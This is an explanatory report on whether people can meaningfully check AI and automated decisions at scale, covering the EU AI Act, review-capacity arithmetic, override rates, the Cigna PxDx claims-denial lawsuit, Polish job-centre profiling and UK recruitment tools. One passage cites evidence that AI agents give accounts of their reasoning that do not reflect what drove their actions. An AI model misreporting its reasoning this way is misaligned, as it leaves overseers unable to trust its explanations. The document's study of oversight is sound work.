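# Can people still check the reasons AI gives? Evidence on human review of AI decisions at scale

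## What checking a reason requires, and how volume limits it

Human review of AI decisions makes a person responsible for approving, changing or rejecting what an AI system proposes. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output and override it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. British law requires extra safeguards for any decision with "no meaningful human involvement". *Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that to meet this test, a person must have real influence over the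 decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

The reviewer often sees an AI-supplied reason alongside the proposal, meaning a statement by an AI system, or by staff using one, of why the decision or claim is correct. Review protects people only if the reviewer can find out whether the reason is sound, but an AI system can write reasons much faster than anyone can check them.

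### Why institutions owe people reasons

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as too low. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the EU. According to the court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy that duty. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might help more. The explanation is meant to let the customer challenge the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a similar right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

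Reasons may also do some good before anyone complains, because officials who know they may have to explain their decisions have an incentive to make ones they can explain. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws this point from the legal literature. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Vredenburgh's 2022 argument, which grounds the right to an explanation in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's own interests to the people who decide. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) defends the duty to explain even decisions that turn out well. On that view, a justification establishes only whether a decision was permissible, while an explanation also reveals the procedure and evidence behind it, which people need to judge whether those in power had the right to decide.

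Vredenburgh and the Court do not quite agree on how accurate an explanation has to be. Vredenburgh accepts simplified explanations that are somewhat inaccurate, provided the standard of accuracy rises with the stakes. The Court wants explanations to give the principles actually applied. The difference matters for AI because a person may end up contesting a reason that played no part in the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, sometimes give accounts of their reasoning that do not reflect what drove their actions. A full check therefore has to establish whether the stated facts are true, whether they support the decision, and whether the decision was based on them.

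The duty to give reasons protects very little unless somebody can check them. An applicant who cannot tell a bad reason from a good one has no grounds for appeal, and an official who expects no check has no incentive to be careful. The effort of writing a plausible defence of a poor decision used to be a mild deterrent, but a language model removes most of that effort. A poor explanation can also do harm. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's watchdog for its own institutions, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with machine recommendations. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily readable explanation. Not every patient or applicant has to do the checking personally. Most people trust their doctors without monitoring each decision,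 which is reasonable partly because other competent people could find the mistakes.

The same gap between a formal right and the ability to use it could open across a whole society, a prospect Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment. As AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government, people could lose influence over all three without any sudden takeover. Institutions have served human interests partly because they could not function without human participation, and that dependence would shrink. Elections and consumer choice might continue, but people would lose the ability to use their formal power to decide, because AI work would be too fast and complex to follow and they would need yet more AI to review it. This argument is about the future and has little direct evidence so far. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science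 with advisers from over 30 countries, calls such society-wide effects highly speculative and adds that researchers lack methods to detect them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Measurement is much easier in a single office with one queue of cases.

### What a real check needs

A real check is one that could have changed the result. The reviewer needs time, access to the evidence, skill, authority to disagree, and freedom from punishment for doing so.

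The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. In an example from the EDPS, a reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a traffic offence. Reviewers also need access to evidence other than the machine's own account. A reviewer who sees only a score and a paragraph justifying it can check whether the paragraph is coherent, but not whether it is true. The need for skill is obvious when the reviewer is checking a brain scan or a credit model. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony in this requirement: organisations install the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working properly.

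A review body can exist and still lack authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. It is harder to see from outside whether reviewers are free from punishment. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Performance targets can have much the same effect. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019, many employees processed automated debt notices without proper review, while management set targets for the number of notices.

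Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw a similar list from philosophy and psychology in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They say an overseer needs causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control is a useful addition because it covers attention. If supervising a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the supervision fails even if the person has a working stop button and knows when to press it.

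Several terms describe how review can fail while a person is still formally in charge. Automation bias is following a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own judgement. For example, a radiologist who would have read a mammogram correctly alone might enter the wrong category because the AI suggested it. Complacency is watching a usually reliable machine less closely than the task requires. In March 2018, for example, the safety driver of an Uber test car in Arizona was watching a television show when the car struck and killed a pedestrian. Airports measure the same lapse by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images. Rubber-stamping is approving without a check that could have led to a different result. The ICO's example is a recruiting manager who only glances at the candidates a tool has marked red before rejecting them. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill because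 a machine now does the work that maintained it. One study of clinicians suggests that doctors who have grown used to AI help find fewer tumours when it is switched off.

These problems need different remedies. Under Article 14, overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias, and awareness may help the radiologist. It will do little for a manager who has a thousand applications to review by Friday and may already know that the tool makes mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who confirm one permission request after another until they stop paying close attention. Some of this is psychological, but much of it comes from having too many requests to check in the time available.

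### The arithmetic of review

Three quantities determine how many errors a group of reviewers will catch.

Time per decision = reviewers × hours ÷ decisions

Coverage (c) = time per decision ÷ time a real check takes, up to a maximum of 1

Errors caught = N × e × c × d

N is the number of decisions, and e is the error rate, the share that are wrong. Coverage is the share of decisions that get a real check. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches among those that get a real check. The checking cost includes the time a real check takes and the skill needed to find out whether a given reason is sound.

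In a hypothetical office, ten reviewers each have 30 hours a week for reviewing, and 18,000 decisions arrive every week. Their combined 300 hours allow 60 seconds per decision. If a real check takes ten minutes, they can check only 10% of the decisions. If 5% of all decisions are wrong and a real check catches 70% of the wrong ones it covers, the reviewers catch 63 of the 900 errors each week. The table shows results under other assumptions.

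| Weekly situation | Time per decision | Coverage | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 decisions, 10 reviewers | 60 seconds | 10% | 900 | 63 | 837 |
| 54,000 decisions, 10 reviewers | 20 seconds | 3.3% | 2,700 | 63 | 2,637 |
| 54,000 decisions, 10 reviewers, error rate halved | 20 seconds | 3.3% | 1,350 | about 32 | about 1,318 |
| 18,000 decisions, 100 reviewers | 10 minutes | 100% | 900 | 630 | 270 |

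When the volume triples, the reviewers still catch 63 errors, because 300 hours allows only 1,800 ten-minute checks however long the queue is. A director who tracks the weekly number of corrections therefore sees no change, even though the number of errors that reach the public has more than tripled. Better machines help, but if volume grows faster than the error rate falls, more people end up with a wrong decision than before, as the third row shows.

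The formula assumes that reviewers check a tenth of the cases properly and approve the rest unchecked. If they instead give every case 60 seconds, they check none properly and catch only obvious errors, fewer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that reviewers choose cases at random, so it underestimates what they could catch if they knew where errors were more likely. For example, if a warning sign such as the system's low confidence led them to 1,800 cases containing half of the 900 errors, they would catch 315. The EDPS recommends a similar approach for high-volume systems, with heavier sampling where risk is high or confidence is low. It also warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, particularly if the system performs worse for a group that the sample underrepresents.

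The detection rate also varies. In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Most offices require this kind of extra effort, since reviewers can approve a decision with one click but must explain a rejection in writing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. So time pressure lowers coverage, and it probably makes the remaining checks more lenient too.

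The natural response is to hire more reviewers. Full coverage in the invented office would take 100, or 300 after the volume triples. Naito works out how long hiring can keep up with the load, which is the number of submissions multiplied by the review time each one needs. If the load grows by a fixed percentage every year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. Hiring is a permanent solution only if the workforce grows at the same percentage rate as the load.

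The model is theoretical, with assumed growth rates, and Naito restricts it to institutions where anyone may submit, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. A hospital department with a stable number of patients may well keep up with its checking. So may any field where a computer can verify the result mechanically, because checking there takes almost no human time. It is less clear whether using a second AI system to review the first would help. Naito objects that a person who remains accountable would have to verify the second system as well. That is true, but testing the second system on cases with known answers could take far less time than reviewing every decision it handles.

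Article 14 of the AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do but does not limit how many decisions each overseer may handle.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of machine proposals that reviewers change or reject. Organisations often cite it to show that their review works, and critics to show that it doesn't. But a low rate alone doesn't show that the machine is good, as a company might claim, or that the reviewers are inattentive, as a critic might. In the table below, reviewers again catch 70% of the errors in the cases they really check, and never override a correct decision.

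| | Machine wrong in 1% of cases | Machine wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every case | Override rate 0.7%; 0.3% of final decisions wrong | Override rate 14%; 6% of final decisions wrong |
| Reviewers check 3% of cases | Override rate 0.02%; about 1% of final decisions wrong | Override rate 0.4%; 19.6% of final decisions wrong |

Three of the four cells have an override rate below 1%. Careful reviewers of the good machine override it more often than barely present reviewers override the bad one, even though the results for the people affected are very different. The label "barely present" may also be unfair, since those reviewers check 3% of cases, which is roughly what the ten reviewers managed at the tripled volume while working all of their hours.

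The same ambiguity arises with Spain's VioGén system, which assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, and that it also raises the question of how independent the officers' judgement was. Under the table's assumptions, a 5% override rate is equally consistent with a system that is wrong in 7% of cases and whose every recommendation gets a real check, and with one that is wrong in half of cases and whose reviewers check one case in seven. About 2% of final decisions would be wrong in the first scenario and 45% in the second.

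A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who distrust a machine or overrate their own judgment also overturn correct outputs. To tell whether reviewers are accepting and overriding the right outputs, an auditor needs information from outside the review process, either the reviewer's own decision, recorded before they see the machine's, or a set of cases to which the auditor already knows the right answer.

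## Insurance doctors who signed denials in batches

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the US, allegedly spent little more than a second on each decision, compared with the minute reviewers had in the invented office. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system Cigna uses to decide certain small claims. The reporters relied on internal company records and interviews with former Cigna doctors and executives. Patients filed a class action in California that July, and a federal judge there has since had to consider whether a doctor's signature is enough to make a decision the doctor's own.

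### From a mismatched code to a signed denial

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Typically, a nurse screens the claim, and then a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, decides it. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna used to pay for cheap tests without reviewing the claims because denying them cost more.

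PxDx let Cigna deny claims with little effort. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each test or procedure acceptable. After treatment, the patient's doctor sends in a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and software checks them against the list. If they match, the system pays automatically. If they don't, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director. According to the former employees, the medical director then signs a whole batch of denials electronically without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one of them said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. The patient gets a letter, signed by the medical director, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

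According to the records ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 in a single month. Over two months, another denied more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures, but no court has yet tested them.

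In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Cigna estimated in a presentation that adding the test to PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had cost $200 to process in the ordinary way, Cigna would have lost money by refusing. The expense of a proper review had protected these patients until Cigna added the test to the list.

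Cigna disputes most of this account. In a public statement, it describes PxDx as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and says that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. Cigna also says that reviews happen after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna's lawyers say that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. They call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but do not give another.

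The 94% figure measures how often the system refuses to pay, not how many refusals were right. Cigna's account of the doctors' role conflicts with the one given by Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list. He defended the system to ProPublica as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny, but he also said no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

### What more time would have bought

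Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or about 74 full-time doctors over the same period. If a real check takes five minutes, the doctors could have checked at most 0.4% of the denials in those 100 hours. Muney acknowledged that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and thought it inefficient.

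But giving doctors five minutes with the same information would not have helped much. A doctor who sees only the two codes and the coverage policy is repeating the software's comparison, and will reach the same answer unless the software has malfunctioned. To reach a different answer, the doctor needs facts that the codes leave out.

Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. He then went to an external reviewer, who read his medical record and, seven months after the test, found it justified. The second Cigna doctor had cited the records and still given a circular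 reason, so opening the file was evidently not enough to ensure a sound review.

PxDx is a rule-based system. People wrote its rules, and it always gives the same answer for the same codes. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits using the process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. By the usual definition, matching codes against a list is a simple algorithm. That simplicity supports what is probably Cigna's best argument, that experts can exercise medical judgement once, when they write the coverage policy, and software can then apply it to everybody. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for a vitamin D test. A doctor who spent a day scrutinising that list would in effect be checking every vitamin D claim, and because Cigna publishes its coverage policies, an outside doctor could do the same. This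 check misses patients whose circumstances don't fit the codes, but it does show which patients those are likely to be.

An AI system that writes its own reasons would lose this advantage. It might read the whole file and explain, with dates and symptoms, why this patient didn't need this test. Its decisions could well be better than PxDx's, because it would use the facts that codes omit. But each explanation would be new, so a reviewer who approved one would learn little about the next and would have to compare every one with the patient's record. Even an explanation that matched the record might not describe what led to the decision. Patients would also find it harder to spot a careless review. Van Terheyden became suspicious because his letter was so vague, and a language model could have produced a specific, attentive-sounding letter in the same 1.2 seconds.

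### Whether a signature counts as a review

Cigna's policies said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. The company argued that PxDx met this requirement because its medical directors used the system and signed the denials. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan requiring a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found Cigna's reading unreasonable even assuming the law gave the company wide discretion to interpret its own plans.

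The judge applied the same reasoning to a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm because they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request.

At this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The judge therefore decided that the alleged conduct would breach Cigna's duties, but not whether it happened. The judge also didn't specify how much review would be enough. If Cigna proved that its doctors spent 20 seconds on each claim, comparing the codes with the policy, a court would have to decide whether repeating the software's work amounts to a medical judgement. The March 2025 ruling only partly answers that question.

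The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms in their plans that covered their treatment. The remaining dispute is over how Cigna made its decisions, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not establish that any particular denial was medically wrong. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue that dispute either, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named and who had been billed $198 for an ultrasound. A Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not handled their claims, since PxDx denials come with a separate letter and none of the three had one on file. They had no evidence to the contrary. Patients who object to how an insurer reviewed their claim must first work out which process it went through, and these three apparently got it wrong even with lawyers.

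Cigna also argued that ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, overrides California's statute. ERISA displaces many state laws that affect employer health plans, which cover most Americans with private insurance, but it spares state laws that regulate insurance. Drozd found that the California statute regulates insurance, partly because it limits what insurers may sell. Under the statute, Californians cannot accept a lower premium in exchange for letting software instead of a doctor decide what is medically necessary.

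The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. In the *Joint Stipulation* of 24 August 2026, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. Subject to the judge's approval, the parties also agreed that the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, and that arguments on that request would run until March 2027. The case shares documents and witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut.

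### What the rules ask of the reviewer

American rules are fairly specific about who must review a denial. Besides the statute in the Cigna case, a 2024 California law, SB 1120, bars AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. Under it, the clinician who makes the decision must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. California's insurance regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of each claim, and a former state insurance commissioner told ProPublica he could hardly imagine that a review lasting a few seconds would comply. Maryland's insurance regulator told the same reporters that state law expects doctors to be objective and flexible in each case, which would be difficult if they were rubber-stamping the software's output.

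Federal requirements vary by type of plan. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled people, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review a medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. For employer plans, ERISA's regulations require the insurer to consult a health professional when it decides an appeal that depends on medical judgement. The ERISA claim against Cigna concerns the first decision, not an appeal. For that decision, the judge relied on the promise in Cigna's own plans, so an insurer might weaken a similar claim by promising less.

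None of these rules sets a minimum review time or limits how many cases one reviewer may handle. A five-minute minimum would limit a full-time doctor to about 2,000 denials a month, compared with the 60,000 that one Cigna doctor allegedly signed in a month. A minimum would be crude, since some claims need 30 seconds and others an hour, and a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. But regulators can count a doctor's cases more easily than they can measure attention. Nobody outside Cigna knew the alleged pace until reporters saw its internal records, and it is similarly hard to verify employers' claims that a person reviews their hiring software's choices. The law firm Reed Smith reports that more state legislatures are proposing to regulate AI in claims review, and warns insurers that the new laws may also restrict algorithms they have used for years.

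### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Patients can scrutinize denials themselves by appealing them. They know things about their condition that a claims doctor may not, and they have a reason to care about the result. But very few appeal. Ali Rogin of PBS News Hour reported that, according to federal data, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 100,000.

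The plaintiffs allege that Cigna relied on this reluctance, and they too give a rate of about 0.2%. Their footnote cites an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. The plaintiffs had employer plans, so the figure may not apply to them. Cigna itself estimated, in a document that ProPublica saw, that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. For 300,000 denials, the first rate would produce 600 appeals and the second 15,000. Neither rate includes claims that doctors resubmit with a new code, so more denials may be corrected than the appeal figures suggest. Even on Cigna's estimate, 95% of patients would not appeal, and many people would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than dispute it.

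UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is being sued in a case over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, an entry in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, the estates of former Medicare Advantage patients say that UnitedHealth relied on AI to deny claims and that the patients lost coverage for this care. They also allege that patients who appealed won over 90% of the time. Even if accurate, that figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't show how often the tool was wrong overall.

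The 90% reversal rate among appealed denials may not hold for all denials, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180. If every appeal was decided correctly, at least 180 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right. The other 99,800 were never reviewed on appeal. To estimate from the 90% how many of those were wrong, we would need to know how much more likely wrongly denied patients are to appeal than rightly denied ones.

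| Wrongly denied patients' likelihood of appealing, relative to rightly denied patients | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 10 times as likely | 47% |
| 100 times as likely | 8% |

A 90% reversal rate among appealed denials is a good reason to investigate a system, but it is not an estimate of how often the system is wrong. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would put the true error rate below 90%, perhaps far below. However, some of the people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal, or die first, which has the opposite effect.

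Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal over the blood test and won his second. A successful appeal may also rest on information the insurer lacked at first. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial if someone showed them that the test was necessary. In such a case, the first doctor might have decided correctly on the evidence supplied, though that excuse is weaker if the evidence was in a file the doctor never opened.

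Patients also have no reason to appeal a decision in their favour. Six employers are suing UnitedHealth over claims it allegedly approved improperly (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*). These employers run self-insured plans, so they pay for their staff's care themselves, including any claims approved by mistake. PxDx could make the same mistake on a large scale. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims it handled, as Cigna's 94% figure would imply, the system paid another 4.7 million without a doctor's review.

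Independent doctors could estimate what share of all the denials were wrong, which appeals cannot show, by reviewing the files of 400 denials chosen at random. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. At five minutes a file, the review would take about 33 hours, a third of the time that Cigna's doctors allegedly spent signing all 300,000 denials.

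## Clerks and recruiters who may overrule a score

Clerks in Polish job centres could overrule how a computer categorised someone they had just interviewed, whereas Cigna's medical directors never met the patients whose claims they refused. From 2014, Polish law required job centres to profile people who registered as unemployed. The clerk worked through a fixed questionnaire and chose each answer from a list on the screen. Some questions covered circumstances such as age, education and time out of work, and others covered how ready the person was to take a job. The software converted the answers into points and used the points to place the person in one of three categories.

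The category, which the clerk could change, determined what help the office could offer. People whom the software placed closest to work mostly received job offers, people in the middle category could get training or subsidised work, and those it placed furthest from work were eligible for very little. Someone put in the wrong category could therefore miss out on a training course.

Clerks rarely changed the category the computer assigned. They cited a lack of time and a fear of trouble with their supervisors, and some considered the computer more objective than they were. They had formal authority and first-hand evidence, but lacked the time and freedom from punishment that a real check also needs. The number of changed categories may slightly understate their influence, because a clerk who wanted a different result could choose different answers during the interview without anyone recording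 an override.

Poland's government dropped profiling in 2019 because of a court ruling unrelated to the scheme's accuracy. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal had found that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the offices could collect for profiling, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation.

### What it costs to disagree

Polish clerks found it easier to agree with the computer than to change its answer. An office can create the same imbalance by requiring staff to explain in writing when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. This makes even careful staff override recommendations less often.

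Suppose a conscientious clerk would spend 30 minutes to prevent one wrong decision, and writing an explanation takes 12 minutes. She has read the file and estimated how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. If she accepts it, her expected loss is that probability times 30 minutes. If she rejects it, her expected loss is the probability that it was right times 30 minutes, plus any time she spends writing.

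| Her estimate that the recommendation is wrong | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting, no explanation needed | Cost of rejecting, explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 minutes | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60% | 18 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |

The paperwork changes her choice in the middle row. She thinks the recommendation is probably wrong, and would reject it if she could do so with one click, but accepts it because she would have to explain a rejection. In general, she rejects a recommendation only if her estimate exceeds

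½ + w ÷ 2H

where w is the writing time and H is the time she would give up to prevent an error. Here the threshold is 70%. She therefore approves every recommendation that she considers between 50% and 70% likely to be wrong, although she has checked the file and has no bias towards the machine. If she would give up only 15 minutes to prevent an error, the threshold rises to 90%. At 12 minutes or less, she never rejects anything.

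A manager could reasonably defend requiring a written reason for each override. If the software is usually right and staff often overrule it on a hunch, the requirement may stop some bad overrides, and it gives a supervisor something to check. Requiring an explanation for acceptances too would bring the threshold back to 50%, but staff would then spend 12 minutes writing about every case. Requiring explanations for only a random sample of acceptances would take less time. If the clerk expects to explain half of them, the threshold falls to 60%.

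### The low scores that nobody reads

In recruitment, the main burden of disagreeing with a low score is the time it takes to read the application. The ICO looked at how British employers use tools that score applicants' fit for a job from their written answers and skills tests. Most employers said the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose manually who went through to the next stage. But the ICO concluded from the evidence that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

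The employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. A manager might therefore weigh one candidate's answers carefully and reject another candidate for the same job with a click because of a low score.

Considering only high scorers is a fairly efficient way to fill a vacancy. A manager who has found 20 good candidates among them gains little by looking for a twenty-first among the low scorers. Most of the harm falls on the applicants, and the employer is unlikely to learn about its mistakes from experience, since it sees how the people it hired perform but not how the others would have done.

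A manager who reads only the high-scoring applications can also override the tool often and still miss every suitable applicant it scored low. Suppose a tool recommends 100 of 1,000 applicants. The manager reads those 100 applications carefully, turns down 60, and rejects the other 900 unread. She has overruled the tool in 6% of all cases and 60% of the cases she read, but every override went against an applicant. If 5% of the low scorers were suitable, the tool wrongly excluded 45 people and she found none of them. Reading all 900 applications would take 75 hours at five minutes each. Reading a random sample of 90 would take seven and a half hours and would probably turn up four or five suitable people, enough to show that the tool was missing some.

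The ICO says employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement for every candidate, including the low scorers, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards that the law then requires. It cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. An employer that automates rejections and applies the safeguards is in a better legal position than one that relies on a review its managers don't carry out.

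The ICO does not accept a defence of fit scores that points to the experts who helped to configure the model, though Cigna could defend its list of diagnoses by pointing to the experts who wrote it. The psychologists and managers who help to configure a model do so long before anyone applies, so they cannot change the result for a particular candidate.

### Green's argument that review makes bad tools acceptable

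The ICO wants organisations with token review to make it real or stop claiming to have it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is more sceptical of the whole approach. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

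Green starts from a conflict that long predates computers. A welfare office should apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to individual circumstances, and an official who does more of one must do less of the other. Governments adopt algorithms partly for consistency, then add a human reviewer to restore flexibility, which in theory gives them the advantages of both.

According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies assign to them. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can, and the documents that do discuss such research usually express reservations. Even if the checking fails, requiring it makes the algorithm easier to adopt. Legislators who might have refused a faulty or controversial tool can approve it because they expect a person to catch its mistakes. When the tool then harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can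 blame the clerk who approved the decision. Green concludes that these policies give a false sense of security and legitimise tools that governments should have rejected.

The harm done by a review requirement depends on what the agency would have done without it. If it would have used the tool anyway, even a weak reviewer catches some errors. But suppose it would have kept its existing officials, who are wrong in 10% of cases, and the tool is wrong in 20%. Reviewers must then catch half of the tool's errors just to match the officials. If a proper check catches 70% of errors, they have to check about 71% of all cases properly. If they manage only 10%, the final error rate is 18.6%, almost double the officials' rate. Green's survey of policy texts shows what policymakers require, but it can't show how often a review clause persuaded them to accept a bad tool.

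Green opposes both banning government algorithms and letting them decide alone. He proposes that an agency first publish a written case for using an algorithm. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. Otherwise, the agency must provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency may use the algorithm only after the public has had a chance to review the case and has approved it through a democratic process.

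This would move much of the scrutiny from individual decisions to the tool and the review process around it. An agency could run one trial before adoption, and its cost would not rise in proportion to the number of cases. But reviewers may do better in a trial than in their ordinary work, because they know they are being studied and may have more time. The agency would have to repeat the trial as the software and the workload changed. Someone outside the agency would also need the skill to judge the evidence, or the public approval could become another formality.

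### Review under stated conditions

Defenders of human review can reply that it fails when organisations neglect it, and that the answer is to specify what reviewers need. California has done this in rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only if a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

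The ICO describes a recruiter who would meet a similar standard in Britain. The tool ranks candidates by their answers to interview questions. The recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate should progress. This is clearly better than glancing at a red label, but it is slow. Reviewing 1,000 candidates at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, so the tool may save little or no reading time. It might still be worth buying if it helped the recruiter notice things she would have missed. But the ICO acknowledges that employers adopt such tools to reduce human labour.

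Conditions of this kind describe the reviewer's knowledge, authority and working methods, but not the share of errors she catches. A recruiter could meet all three parts of the Californian test and still agree with most of the tool's mistakes. Green's demand for evidence addresses this gap, because a trial could measure whether reviewers who meet the conditions make better decisions. An agency could combine the two approaches, at least if it is willing to drop a tool when the trial goes badly.

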